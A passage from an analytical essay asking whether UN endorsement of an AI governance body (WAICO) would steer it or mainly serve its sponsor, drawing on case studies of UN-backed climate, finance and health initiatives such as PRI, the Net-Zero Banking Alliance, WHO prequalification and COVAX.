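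Public support could push a government towards a standard if campaigners can point to an international commitment. Chilton describes how they can then argue both that a policy is unfair and that their government promised to change it. But if the UN endorses an AI body without asking for any commitments, campaigners in the body's member countries have no broken promise to point to, however much people trust the UN.

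### The case for approving first and asking later

A UN official could accept most of this and still have gone to Shanghai. China would have founded WAICO anyway. If the UN had set conditions that China found too demanding, China would not have met them and the UN would have had no contact with WAICO. By attending, the UN at least gets to know the people who run it.

Contact might then bring influence in several ways. Officials who attend annual UN meetings on testing may get used to explaining their methods to foreigners. Working groups may agree on the definitions a common test needs. A body that advertises the UN's support also invites awkward questions when it behaves badly.

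*Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* offers some support from research on rival institutions. When negotiations over reform stall, dissatisfied states can show they are serious by founding a rival body, because doing so is costly. Cooperation suffers at first, but the old and new institutions may later accommodate each other, which can leave both sides better off. One of the paper's cases is development finance, where states set up new lenders alongside the old ones. On this view, the UN should treat WAICO as an opening offer in negotiations.

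There is also evidence that states can't easily turn the UN to their own ends. Arias and Hulvey looked at 12,481 projects from 11 UN agencies and found that electing a Chinese head did little to steer projects towards China's partners. An experiment with 200 staff of international organisations found no such bias either. Lowy Institute's *Mixed success for China in United Nations influence efforts* quotes the researchers Fung and Lam, who call the UN's liberal values "remarkably durable" despite Chinese efforts to refocus its mission.

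But this shows only that sponsors don't change the UN much, and the reply needs the UN to change sponsors. Shared vocabulary can also pass from the sponsor to the UN, as it did when UN texts adopted the name of China's Belt and Road Initiative. Approving first makes sense if contact builds the UN's influence over the sponsor faster than recruitment makes the sponsor independent of the UN. The case is stronger if the UN starts with something small, like attendance, and withholds stronger forms of approval. If the UN has still asked for nothing after several years, the argument has failed by its own standard.

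### How to tell steering from sponsor benefit

Five questions help to show whether a particular endorsement steers an initiative or serves its sponsor. One bad answer doesn't settle the matter, since quiet persuasion can work without formal conditions.

1. Did the UN ask for anything in advance? A requirement counts if someone wrote it down before the approval and the approval depended on it. Guterres's call in Shanghai for common approaches to testing doesn't qualify, because he had already come.
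2. Did the body's rules change? The place to look is its charter, membership terms and test procedures, before and after. New wording about safety or fairness means little.
3. Do outsiders check conduct? A body's reports about itself are not enough. It matters who picks the inspectors, what they can see (for AI, whether they can examine the models), and whether they publish what they find.
4. Can the body lose the approval? A written procedure for delisting is a start, but a case in which the UN used it against a powerful member is much better evidence.
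5. Did outcomes differ from what the sponsor would have done anyway? This is the hardest to answer, because the UN can choose to endorse things that were going to happen. Anjum and colleagues suspect that it picks reforms partly for their political viability, which would make its endorsements look more effective than they are. One check is to compare what the sponsor did with what it had announced before the endorsement. Another is to look at similar bodies that the UN didn't endorse. If WAICO adopts a test for dangerous capabilities in 2027, it matters whether Chinese regulators already required that test before July 2026, and whether institutes outside WAICO were adopting it at the same time.

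## What does environmental governance show?

Environmental policy is a good test of these questions because the UN has endorsed thousands of voluntary environmental schemes and researchers have studied what many of them did. Steering of this kind is common in climate policy. Hale and Roger (2014), in *Orchestration and transnational climate governance*, compiled a dataset of cross-border initiatives through which cities, companies and other groups try to cut emissions, and found that states or international organisations had orchestrated nearly a third of them. The UN's conditions for endorsement varied widely, from a report every two years to a plan for giving up fossil fuels.

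### The Johannesburg partnerships

At the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg, the UN invited governments, companies, charities and its own agencies to form partnerships on problems such as clean water and energy. By February 2008 it had registered 334 partnerships, according to the United Nations' *Partnerships for sustainable development* (2008). Governments took part in 83% and UN bodies in 62%.

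The UN mostly offered partnerships visibility. *Partnership Registration*, a guide from the UN's economic and social department (UN DESA), lists an entry in a public database, a mention in summary reports and a place at partnership fairs, where members might find new partners or money. In return, partnerships had to be consistent with agreed guidelines, which included a balance of regions and a predictable source of funding. Registered partnerships were also expected to report on their work, preferably every two years. The guide sets no penalty for failing to report, and the UN relied on what partnerships chose to tell it.

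The best-known count of the results comes from a 2012 book edited by Pattberg, Biermann, Chan and Mert, which Pattberg and Widerberg (2015) summarise in *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development*. More than five years after the summit, about 38% of the partnerships had little or no measurable output. Another 86 were active, but their activities had no direct relation to their announced goals, which brings the number of failures to 211. Pattberg and Widerberg give the sample as 340, but their figures fit better with 330, the total in a paper published by Friends of Governance. On that total, 64% of the partnerships failed and 36% did something that matched their goals.

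Many of the partnerships lacked the means to do what they promised. Only 30% seemed to have any staff, 23% had office space and 15% had a budget plan. In reports to the UN, however, 44% said they had secured money and another 36% reported help in kind. A budget plan isn't the same as money, so the two sets of figures don't directly contradict each other, but the self-reports alone made the partnerships look far better equipped than they were.

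There is also evidence that the partnerships benefited their sponsors. According to Pattberg and Widerberg, some served to win UN recognition for contested technologies, including nuclear energy, biofuels and PVC. Friends of Governance cite Thomas Hale's 2003 observation that many partnerships were existing projects under a new label. The UN reported that only 8% predated the summit and that these had to show they were adding something. But sponsors could easily present old projects as new, and the UN had nobody checking.

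None of this proves that registration did harm, because nobody compared the registered partnerships with similar unregistered ones, which may have done even worse. The counts also measure output, such as publications or training courses, and a partnership can produce many of these without improving anybody's water. But the counts do show that a UN listing was not a reliable sign of a working partnership.

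The UN later set up a similar but larger registry for its Sustainable Development Goals. *A Study of Partnerships and Initiatives Registered on the UN SDG Partnerships* (Clough, Long and Rietig), which UN DESA commissioned, counted 3,967 registrations but only 494 progress updates. Even among partnerships that included a UN body, only 13.5% had sent an update. Asked by the researchers what they would most value from the UN, initiatives named money, technical expertise and access to UN events and processes. Few partners would have missed a listing much, so it gave the UN little leverage.

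### Two standards that spread

The UN did better when it helped to start a standard in a field that had none. In the 1990s, companies that wanted to publish figures on their pollution or treatment of workers had no agreed format. CERES, a Boston group of investors and environmentalists, started the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) in 1997 to write one. UNEP joined soon afterwards. *International regulation without international government* notes that the agency described its role as that of an international catalyst. UNEP lent the project its name and contacts, and asked companies only to use the format.

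A reporting format becomes more useful as more companies use it, because investors can compare two companies only if both report the same things in the same way. So a company choosing a format in 2000 probably cared less about the details than about which format everyone else would choose. UNEP's backing gave companies a clue about which one that would be, and each company that adopted the format gave the next a stronger reason to do the same. If a rival format had already been established, UNEP's backing would have had much less influence, because companies using the rival would have had to give up comparability with its other users to switch.

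The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) followed in 2006. UNEP's Finance Initiative, which works with banks, insurers and investors, set it up with the UN Global Compact. Signatories commit to six principles, among them taking environmental, social and governance issues into account when they invest and reporting on their progress. The wording leaves them a lot of room because, according to PRI's *Active Ownership 2.0*, the commitment applies "where consistent with our fiduciary responsibilities", meaning their duties to the people whose money they manage.

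By about 2016, PRI had 1,500 signatories managing $62 trillion. *From Principles to Performance*, an evaluation of its first ten years, credits it with putting responsible investment on the agenda of investors and policymakers. PRI also created demand for the GRI, another UN-backed scheme, by suggesting that signatories ask companies for standardised reports using tools such as the GRI. Shareholders can press companies for these reports in a way that UNEP can't.

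Orchestration theorists had expected an organisation to orchestrate where it was already the accepted focus. *Governing where focality is low* (2015) found the opposite with UNEP. Other organisations were more central in finance, but UNEP moved into it partly to show that it was still relevant in a crowded field. Its member states disagreed about binding environmental rules for business, and their moderate oversight left its offices in Paris and Geneva free to experiment. This is somewhat encouraging for the UN, which isn't the obvious authority on AI testing either. But UNEP reached responsible investment before any dominant rival did, and the UN can't get ahead of AI bodies that already exist.

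PRI also eventually tightened its membership rules. Signatories had always had to report, but in 2018 PRI began requiring a written policy covering more than half of an investor's assets, staff to carry it out, and oversight by senior managers. Investors that fell short had two years to comply. More than a hundred did not meet the requirements at the start, and in 2020 PRI delisted five.

One could read this as a success, since a credible threat got most of the laggards to comply and PRI hardly had to use it. It's also possible that the requirements were so low that an investor could meet them by writing a document and changing someone's job title. Probably both are true. The five delisted signatories were not among the industry's largest, and PRI had more than 3,000 signatories by then, so it risked very little by removing them. In 2020, PRI didn't face the harder test of removing a member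 whose departure would hurt it.

### The climate registry

The secretariat of the UN climate treaty (UNFCCC) opened a public registry of voluntary climate action at the end of 2014, with just over 1,000 entries. The registry, first called NAZCA and now the Global Climate Action Portal, lists pledges by cities, companies, investors and other actors that can't sign a climate treaty. According to *The Marrakech Partnership for Global Climate Action* (2024), it was partly meant to give the organisers of the 2015 Paris conference something to show if governments failed to agree on a treaty.

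In return for a pledge, the UN offered a public listing, events at the yearly climate talks and the attention of two "High-Level Champions", who promote voluntary action. To join, an actor had to enlist with one of several approved organisations, such as the Carbon Disclosure Project or the Global Covenant of Mayors. Those organisations track the pledges and report to the secretariat. The UN thus used one layer of intermediaries to monitor another, so it did not have to pay for inspectors. But it is unclear how strictly the approved organisations compare pledges with results.

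The registry grew from around 18,000 actors in 2020 to over 43,000 in 2025, while the number of joint initiatives rose from 149 to 243 (UNFCCC, *Yearbook of Global Climate Action 2025*, 2025). Performance did not keep pace. *Effective and geographically balanced* (Chan, Falkner and colleagues, 2016) examined 52 actions launched at a UN climate summit in 2014. After a year, these were producing more than the record of earlier partnerships suggested they would, although projects on adapting to climate change lagged behind. Later results were less encouraging. *Assessing the effectiveness of orchestrated climate action from five years of summits* (Chan, Hale and colleagues, 2022) studied 276 initiatives and found no improvement among those linked to more recent summits. Global Data Lab's *CoAct Database*, which tracks such initiatives, shows output effectiveness rising until 2018 and stagnating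 since.

*Ten years of Paris Agreement*, by the Indian think tank CEEW, examined 203 initiatives and found that about 5% had achieved their goals, while more than a fifth had stalled or gone quiet. The stalled initiatives are more worrying than the 5% figure, because goals set for 2030 were not yet due in 2024. The UN was good at launching initiatives but much less good at following up on them. ACHIEVE, BioCAM4 and CAMDA (2025), three research projects that made a joint submission to the UN, blame a lack of systematic tracking, which meant that struggling initiatives got no attention.

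The 2022 study suggests that summits could get better results when they insisted on minimal requirements for how an initiative was organised. CEEW found more progress among initiatives with targets, monitoring and a budget. These requirements are modest and leave members free to choose their own goals.

Participants were also unevenly spread across the world. Around 85% of those in the registry came from the Global North in 2016 and 79% in 2022. Western Europe and its allied group of countries had almost 17,000 participants and Africa about 600. Many companies in the North have supply chains in the South, so the activities are probably spread more evenly than the participants. Anyone could join in principle, but joining takes staff, emissions data and some familiarity with the UN, and rich cities and companies have more of all three. Radboud University's *A decade of climate action* (2025)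 reports that leadership of the initiatives also remains concentrated in Europe and North America.

Bäckstrand and Kuyper (2017), in *The democratic legitimacy of orchestration*, found that the climate secretariat's efforts fell short of democratic standards, above all in participation and accountability. When the champions asked for advice in 2016 on how to scale up climate action, they got about 60 submissions, roughly half of them from environmental groups and business. Similar calls in 2019 and 2020 drew about 40 each. People affected by the projects have almost no way to penalise anyone if a project goes wrong. *The Marrakech Partnership for Global Climate Action* argues that the orchestrator should be responsible for withdrawing support from intermediaries that violate those people's rights.

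This should worry anyone who hopes that UN involvement will make AI governance more representative. The UN can invite the 118 countries that had no part in the older AI initiatives, but an invitation isn't enough if they have nobody to send.

### Race to Zero and the banks

Race to Zero, which the climate champions run, required much more than a listing did. Its members promise to reach net zero by 2050 at the latest, which means cutting greenhouse gas emissions until removals balance what is left. Over 1,000 cities, more than 5,000 businesses and 441 large investors have joined.

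Finance had its own groups. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance started in 2021 under UNEP's Finance Initiative. At its peak it had nearly 150 members (AFP, *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations*, 2025), which held more than 40% of the world's banking assets (Mexico Business News, *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down*, 2025). Banks had to set targets for cutting the emissions that their lending finances. Asset managers and insurers had similar alliances, all under an umbrella group, the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero (GFANZ). Its alliances had to be accredited by Race to Zero, so the UN campaign's criteria reached the world's biggest banks indirectly.

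Critics suspected many members of making promises they had no plan to keep. At the Glasgow climate conference in November 2021, Guterres announced an expert group to develop standards for net-zero pledges. Race to Zero raised its own criteria the following summer. The table lists the changes in the criteria alongside events in US politics.

| When | Conditions | Pressure in the US | What members did |
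|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Race to Zero tells members to phase out fossil fuels, except where the emissions are captured | Republicans attack climate-minded investing | Several large US banks threaten to leave |
| September–October 2022 | Race to Zero softens its wording, and GFANZ makes the link to the campaign optional | 19 states open an investigation into six banks | The banks stay |
| December 2022 to mid-2023 | No major change | State officials warn insurers about antitrust law | Vanguard leaves the asset managers' alliance, and many insurers leave theirs |
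| March 2024 | The bank alliance extends its targets to share and bond sales | Republicans in Congress investigate climate alliances | No large US bank leaves |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | No major change | Donald Trump has won the election | The six largest US banks leave |
| April to August 2025 | The bank alliance loosens its guidance | Trump is in office | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave |

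The expert group published its report, *Integrity Matters*, in November 2022, less than two weeks after GFANZ had loosened its ties to Race to Zero. The group, chaired by former Canadian environment minister Catherine McKenna, said that nobody could claim to be net zero while investing in new fossil fuel supply, buying cheap carbon credits instead of cutting emissions, or lobbying against climate policy. It wanted yearly public reports with independently checked figures, and it wanted governments to turn voluntary pledges into regulation. These demands were considerably stricter than those the banks had just resisted, and the UN had no way to make the alliances adopt them.

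The 2022 rows show the closest thing to a test of stricter criteria. The banks objected and threatened to leave, Race to Zero and GFANZ made concessions, and the banks stayed for another two years. But the banks' main complaint was legal, so this wasn't a clean test. US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing among themselves to refuse business to a customer, and some Republicans argued that an alliance of banks promising to stop financing coal or oil was such an agreement.

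By December 2024, nine months had passed since the alliance last tightened its criteria, and that change hadn't driven out any of the large US banks, so the banks weren't reacting to a new demand. The election, however, was only a month old. ESG Dive (2025), a trade news site, reports that the exodus began in the US and spread to Canada. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) also mentions US lawmakers' allegations that membership breached antitrust rules. Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) reports that the alliance released more flexible guidance in April 2025, but this didn't stop the losses. If strict criteria had been the main problem, loosening them should have helped.

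So US pressure seems to explain the timing of the departures much better than the criteria do, but it doesn't explain all of them. European banks had less to fear from Washington, although most do business in the US. They may also have left because others had. When a bank's main competitors are in the alliance, they share the burden of turning away oil clients, but once they leave, the remaining members lose that business to them.

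The remaining members voted in autumn 2025 to end the banking alliance as a membership body, and it ceased operations on 3 October. Its guidance is still available to banks. The asset managers' alliance had suspended its work in January, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. It announced in October that it would return without the commitment to net zero by 2050, citing "jurisdictional realities" among its reasons, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

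### Who joins and who leaves

It's hard to say how much any of these conditions changed members' behavior, because members chose whether to join. Suppose that 30 out of 100 banks already plan to stop lending to coal mines. An alliance that requires its members to stop will attract those 30 and have perfect compliance without having changed a single loan. The same problem affects the finding that climate initiatives with budgets and monitoring do better. Monitoring may improve an initiative, or people who are serious about an initiative may be more likely to set up monitoring.

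Banks' behavior after leaving the alliance is a partial check on whether it constrained them. If it had been holding them to targets they didn't want, one would expect them to drop the targets when they left. Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* reports that Wells Fargo did so but the other five big US banks kept theirs. Most of them might have set such targets anyway or, more hopefully, membership might have led them to set targets that they then got used to. The Sierra Club, which campaigns against fossil fuels, judged the surviving targets too weak to meet global climate goals and found that banks were still heavily financing new fossil fuel projects. If it is right, there was little change in the banks' conduct to attribute to the alliance.

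The departures also add a term to the model of the sponsor's choice. That model weighed the value of an endorsement (V) against the cost of meeting its conditions (C), but membership also caused the banks trouble with their own government (P). A member stays as long as V is greater than C + P. With invented numbers, a bank with V at 10, C at 4 and P at 1 is better off by 5 and stays. If P rises to 9, the bank is worse off by 3 and leaves. Halving C to 2 wouldn't keep it, because it would still be worse off by 1.

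The UN controls C, has some influence over V and has almost none over P. Loosening the guidance in 2025 was therefore a poor remedy. It didn't remove what was driving members away, and it made the label less valuable to those who had joined because the label meant something. Substantive conditions are also the most likely to provoke a hostile government, since an alliance that asked for nothing would have given antitrust lawyers little to complain about.

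PRI's requirements lasted because C was small, and in 2018 P was small as well. For AI, a shared reporting format or set of test definitions is more like PRI's requirements, and a promise not to release certain models is more like the banks' promise on fossil fuels. An American AI company that made such a promise jointly with its competitors could face a similar antitrust complaint, especially if the US government disliked the scheme. A state that sponsors an initiative, as China did with the UN-backed green coalition for its Belt and Road Initiative, has no government above it, so it can join without the banks' political risk, but also without anyone at home pressing it to keep its commitments.

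## What does health governance show?

Unlike UNEP in responsible investment, the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has had to work beside rivals with much more money. Gavi, an alliance of governments, foundations, companies and UN bodies, began supplying vaccines to poor countries in 2000. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria followed in 2002, and PEPFAR, the US government's AIDS programme, in 2003. WHO couldn't command any of them. Aligning their work should still have been easier than aligning AI safety initiatives, because all these organisations wanted fewer people to die of the same diseases.

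### WHO and its richer rivals

WHO's constitution makes it the coordinating authority on international health work, but other organisations had much of the money. *The World Health Organization and the Struggle to Coordinate Global Health Research* (Weisz, 2025) describes how WHO has tried to coordinate medical research since the 1970s, held back by its institutional weaknesses and by the arrival in the 1990s of funders like the World Bank and the Gates Foundation. *Who pays for cooperation in global health?* (Clinton and Sridhar, 2017) compares the finances of WHO, the World Bank, Gavi and the Global Fund. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation had a disproportionate role in funding three of the four, so a few donors could favour whichever organisation suited them.

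WHO responded by orchestrating, with very different results in the two areas Hanrieder compared: monitoring disease outbreaks and giving technical assistance to poor countries. In outbreak monitoring, other organisations accepted WHO as the central body. New groups with useful information became its allies, and their help gave it more freedom from its member states. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, for example, WHO advised travellers to avoid Toronto, and the Canadian government protested. WHO had no such central place in technical assistance, where a health minister who needs vaccines has more reason to call Gavi, and the newcomers increasingly frustrated its attempts to steer.

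Hanrieder's comparison suggests that a weak organisation can benefit from a crowded field if everyone already brings their information to it. The UN's Scientific Panel on AI could play this role, since it pools evidence and has no money to hand out. But national testing institutes would first have to see it as the natural place to send their results.

WHO has also started to copy the fundraising campaigns of partnerships like Gavi. In *WHO's 'Investment Round'*, Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng ask whether it will gain from this. Gavi is practised at fundraising. During one campaign it sent 14 staff to the UN General Assembly, where they took part in over 50 events, and it has paid a lobbying firm in Washington for a decade. WHO now competes for donations with organisations it is supposed to coordinate, which is unlikely to make coordination easier.

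### The Three Ones

By 2004, a government fighting AIDS might have to deal with a separate plan, committee and set of reports for each donor. That April, UNAIDS, the UN's joint programme on HIV and AIDS, co-chaired a meeting in Washington with the British and American governments. Donors and developing countries agreed there that each country would have one plan of action to guide everybody's work, one national coordinating authority, and one monitoring and evaluation system. UNAIDS's *Landmark agreement reached in fight against AIDS* (2004) calls these the "Three Ones".

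The largest donors publicly accepted a UN-backed common standard, but they had not agreed on how much it required. *Collaboration with UNAIDS*, a page from PEPFAR, the US AIDS programme, said that the principles did not oblige all contributors to "do the same things in the same ways". PEPFAR could therefore support the Three Ones and keep its own procedures. UNAIDS published progress reports, and *The "Three Ones" in action* included countries' assessments of their donors, but UNAIDS had no penalty for donors that did badly.

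Several years later, *National and subnational HIV/AIDS coordination* (2010) examined seven countries that had received Global Fund money for AIDS. All seven had a national AIDS council or equivalent before the grants arrived, but new coordinating bodies had appeared as the number of donors grew, and some countries had several with overlapping responsibilities. China's State Council had run a coordinating body since 1996. In 2002 China added the committee that the Global Fund requires of its recipients, and in 2004 it added another State Council office.

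*Global health initiatives in Africa*, a review of the literature, reports that the Global Fund's separate reporting systems raised the burden on recipients. It also reports complaints about PEPFAR's conditions, its lack of transparency and its unwillingness to involve other donors in planning, but finds some improvement over time.

Rwanda did much better. According to *Transitioning to Country Ownership of HIV Programs in Rwanda*, PEPFAR-funded NGOs there aligned their services with the national plan, followed the health ministry's treatment protocol and used a common system for buying and distributing HIV drugs. The principles and some of the donors were the same as elsewhere, so the difference was probably Rwanda's government, which endorsed the Three Ones from the start. Groups that run clinics in a country need its government's cooperation more than they need UNAIDS's approval.

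### The International Health Partnership

The next attempt had targets and monitoring. In 2007, 26 governments, agencies and other funders signed a compact creating the International Health Partnership (IHP+). WHO and the World Bank jointly hosted its staff. Donors promised to support a single national health plan in each country, record their aid in the national budget, commit money years ahead, and use the country's own purchasing and accounting systems instead of building parallel ones.

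An independent consortium of research and advocacy groups monitored donors against twelve targets. It relied on donors to take part voluntarily and fill in the surveys themselves, and nobody verified their answers. In the 2010 round, 15 donors reported on their work in up to ten countries.

| What donors promised | Baseline (2005–07) | 2009 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid recorded in the national health budget | 52% | 79% | 85% |
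| Aid committed for three years or more | 75% | 70% | 90% |
| Aid spent through national purchasing systems | 60% | 53% | 80% |
| Aid paid out in the year the donor had scheduled it | 92% | 95% | 90% |

Donors met the last target, but they had already exceeded it at the baseline. They improved most at recording aid in the budget, which mainly requires telling the government what they plan to spend. Their use of national purchasing systems, which requires giving up control, fell. The figure may understate this use, since it left out some money that donors paid straight into government budgets.

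Two years later, Taylor and Lush (2012), in *Progress in the International Health Partnership & Related Initiatives (IHP+)*, reported that donors had met three of the twelve targets, the same three as in 2010. Donors had met two of these by 2009, before reporting began. Only 36 of 56 signatories supplied data. The partnership's independent advisers suspected that some of the others were trying "to convey the impression of participation" while their commitment faded. The United States, the biggest government donor, had not signed. The Gates Foundation had signed but did not take part in the 2010 monitoring.

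The advisers still thought the partnership deserved credit. Many signatories had reported their own failures, which suggests some honesty in the figures, and governments had taken more of a lead in planning. The advisers also thought the secretariat had brokered changes that very likely would not have happened without it, but they had no comparison group to test this.

The last round before the partnership changed its name and widened its remit shows much the same pattern. According to IHP+ (2016), every donor said it aligned its programmes with national priorities, but 47% relied only on the national monitoring system, and 41% used national purchasing systems for at least some of what they bought. Donors that had taken part since 2012 used national financial systems no more than they had then. Half the governments said they got too little help to improve their purchasing systems, while donors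 in every country considered the help sufficient.

Donors had some good reasons to hold back. In 2016 only 55% of the participating governments had financial systems that met accepted good practice, and a donor that loses money to a badly run ministry has to explain the loss to its own parliament. Complying with a UN-backed compact was therefore risky, and the compact offered donors little in return.

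### A seal that buyers require

WHO had far more influence with prequalification, which checks whether particular medicines, vaccines and diagnostic tests are good enough for international buyers. It began with vaccines in the late 1980s. WHO added medicines in 2001 because UN agencies needed a way to choose good-quality products, according to *A quiet revolution in global public health* (2014). WHO says the medicines programme first covered HIV drugs, then expanded to malaria, tuberculosis and reproductive health, and more recently to some cancer treatments and insulin.

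For a medicine, the process works roughly like this:

1. WHO announces which products it will consider, and a manufacturer applies with a file of evidence on what the medicine contains, how the factory makes it and how long it keeps. For a copy of an existing drug, the file normally has to show that the body absorbs it in the same way as the original.
2. Assessors, many of them from national regulators, examine the file and send back questions.
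3. Inspectors visit the factory and, where necessary, the laboratory that ran the human studies.
4. If the product passes, WHO puts it on a public list.
5. WHO keeps checking after that. Manufacturers must report changes, inspectors return, and WHO can suspend or remove a product.

For vaccines, WHO also tests samples from several batches and requires the producing country to have a competent regulator that oversees the manufacturer. It considers practical matters too, such as whether a clinic with poor refrigeration could use the vaccine.

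WHO's threat of removal is credible. In 2004 it took AIDS drugs made by Cipla and Ranbaxy, two large Indian manufacturers, off the list after inspectors found problems with the studies supporting them. The five investors that PRI delisted were minor members by comparison.

The Global Fund competes with WHO for donor money, yet it became one of the most important users of WHO's prequalification list. It paid for medicines in many countries with weak regulators and had no inspectors of its own. Its quality policy defines prequalified medicines as those considered acceptable for purchase by the UN. According to the Global Fund's *Medicines*, grant recipients can buy HIV, tuberculosis and malaria medicines that WHO has prequalified or that a strict national regulator has approved. Gavi buys mainly through UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which uses WHO's list for vaccines.

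Other buyers followed. Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO prequalification* found that most international purchasing agencies make the list a key requirement in their tenders for the products it covers. In a March 2026 call to manufacturers of tuberculosis products, the Global Fund (2026) gave consistent quality standards and less duplicated effort among buyers as reasons for such rules. As with the GRI's reporting format, each new user made the standard more useful to the rest. Manufacturers had more reason to apply, and as the list grew, more buyers could require it without running short of suppliers.

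In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set up its own fast review of cheap AIDS drugs for PEPFAR to buy, rather than simply accepting WHO's seal. WHO later listed drugs that the FDA had cleared, so manufacturers didn't have to go through two full assessments. As a result, most large buyers treat a small set of approvals as equivalent, which may be a more realistic goal for AI testing than one method run by one institution.

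Prequalification influences manufacturers because sales depend on it. Suppose that upgrading a factory would cost a drug maker $3 million, and that prequalification would bring contracts worth $20 million in profit. If inspectors are as accurate as the strict endorser in the model of the sponsor's choice, upgrading is worth $16 million to the maker, so it upgrades. If WHO's approval brought only prestige, adding $2 million in profit, the same inspections would make the upgrade worth $1.6 million, and the maker wouldn't upgrade. These numbers are invented, but manufacturers do seem to think this way. Health Policy Watch reports that they seek the label to sell in bulk to buyers like Gavi and the Global Fund.

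Rival organisations also have to change little to use the seal. The Three Ones would have required the Global Fund to give up some of its own procedures, whereas using WHO's list saves the Fund from inspecting factories and gives it a defence if it is criticised for buying a bad drug. Manufacturers bear most of the burden of compliance.

Prequalification has limits. Rethink Priorities estimates that it covers only about a tenth of the products on WHO's list of essential medicines. Manufacturers find parts of the process confusing, and approval takes 17 months on average, according to a study that Health Policy Watch describes. An AI model might be obsolete by then, so a similar scheme for AI would have to approve developers' testing procedures instead of individual models, or work much faster. As with the climate alliances, it's hard to tell which factories improved because of prequalification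 and which already met the standard. A company can also meet WHO's standard for the pills it exports but not for those it sells at home.

### When rich countries bought for themselves

Covid-19 tested whether coordination would survive when governments wanted the same scarce product. WHO and other health organisations launched the Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator (ACT-A) in April 2020 to develop tests, treatments and vaccines and share them fairly. Its vaccine arm, COVAX, was a buyers' club of 193 countries. Rich members would pay for their own doses, adding to the club's bargaining power, and donors would pay for 92 poorer countries. WHO, Gavi, UNICEF and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, ran COVAX together.

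Rich countries wanted to join COVAX while staying free to buy vaccines outside it. *Risky business* describes how COVAX let its members make their own deals with manufacturers, which the European Union's vaccine buyers' club did not allow. Under pressure from the United Kingdom, COVAX also let them choose which of its vaccines to commit to. This turned it into an "insurance policy" for countries that might buy elsewhere. Race to Zero also made concessions to keep its banks, but those banks still had targets to meet. COVAX's concessions kept rich countries as members but gave up most of the orders it needed from them.

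Manufacturers filled rich countries' early orders for COVID-19 vaccines first. By December 2021, health workers had given 9.72 billion doses worldwide, but only 73 million, less than 1%, in low-income countries, according to *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity*. COVAX had delivered 957 million doses, under half of what it had promised, and contracts reserved a fifth of those for high-income countries.

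Norway and South Africa, which chaired the council that guided ACT-A, commissioned an external evaluation in 2022. Open Consultants had three months to complete it. The firm drew on more than 100 interviews, 71 survey responses and 13 written submissions, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Lessons learned from the independent evaluation of the ACT-Accelerator* (2022). WHO's *External Evaluation of the Access To COVID-19 Tools Accelerator (ACT-A)* (2022) notes that the firm later corrected some factual errors and that the agencies involved published comments on the evaluation.

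The evaluation's main criticism was that COVAX had been "too ambitious" in trying to buy vaccines for the whole world (Health Policy Watch, *COVAX, the Global COVID-19 Vaccine Platform, was 'Too Ambitious'*). High-income countries hadn't bought through it, so it couldn't shape the market, and the evaluators thought a future scheme might do better to focus on the poorest countries. Almost two-thirds of survey respondents said nobody should copy ACT-A's way of working, complaining of weak accountability and too little say for poorer countries. Respondents still gave COVAX 7.5 out of 10 for improving access in the 92 countries that donors supported, the highest rating in the survey. ACT-A also raised $23.5 billion, though too slowly.

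A later evaluation, RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), found that COVAX distributed nearly two billion doses, mainly to low-income countries, but did not achieve its original goal of equal access worldwide. It credited strong coordination among the partner agencies for part of COVAX's achievements. The four agencies that ran COVAX commissioned the evaluation, but its criticism of their results makes this praise more believable.

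Coordination held fairly well among the agencies and broke down among the governments. *Key Takeaways from the ACT-Accelerator* (Dodson, 2022) reports that Mike Ryan, WHO's head of emergencies, blamed every failure of COVAX on countries that didn't want to share, and none on its design. This seems a little generous to the designers, who had agreed to the side deals. But they had no way to forbid those deals, and stricter rules might have left COVAX with no rich members. In AI, institutes in rival countries might likewise work well together on test methods until a government decides that a result is too important to share.

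### After the US withdrawal

President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. WHO lost its largest funder, and the biggest national donor in global health left the organisation that is supposed to coordinate donors. *The battle for global health supremacy* (Seitz, 2026) found that fragmentation and a breakdown in funding preoccupied the World Health Assembly in May 2026, as a growing number of organisations competed for resources and influence. *Global Health in Crisis* (Seitz, 2026), a briefing from the same month, described massive cuts in public money and a growing dependence on private actors.

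Aid cuts also weaken the link between prequalification and funding. The Global Fund can require prequalified medicines only when it pays for them. When a grant shrinks and a health ministry starts buying with its own budget, the choice passes to the ministry and its regulator. *Ensuring access to life-saving medicines as countries shift from Global Fund support* (2019) warned about the risks of this shift before the latest cuts. According to a 2026 Global Fund board paper, countries are taking on more of the financing and purchasing is fragmenting. Countries can use the Fund's bulk-buying service with their own money, but these orders remain a small share of the total, partly because countries have to pay in advance.

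The United States may still end up relying on WHO's prequalification, even though it has left WHO. Before January 2025 the US government bought HIV and malaria products through its own contractor, alongside its contributions to the Global Fund, according to *The America First Global Health Strategy and Pooled Procurement* by KFF, a US health policy organisation. KFF mentions buying through the Global Fund's platform as a potential new model. If the US government chose it, American aid would pass through a system that accepts WHO's prequalification. A government can leave a UN body and keep using its technical work, as long as the work is useful and somebody still pays for it.

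### Who adopts, and who pays otherwise

WHO's rivals adopted its standard when it saved them work and when buyers with large budgets were willing to insist on it. It also helped that the Global Fund could accept approvals from strict national regulators alongside WHO's. The rivals mostly resisted standards that required them to give up their own reporting systems or control over their money. Both kinds of standard had UN endorsement, so endorsement alone can't explain the difference. Rwanda's experience suggests that a determined recipient government can sometimes overcome this resistance when a UN agency can't.

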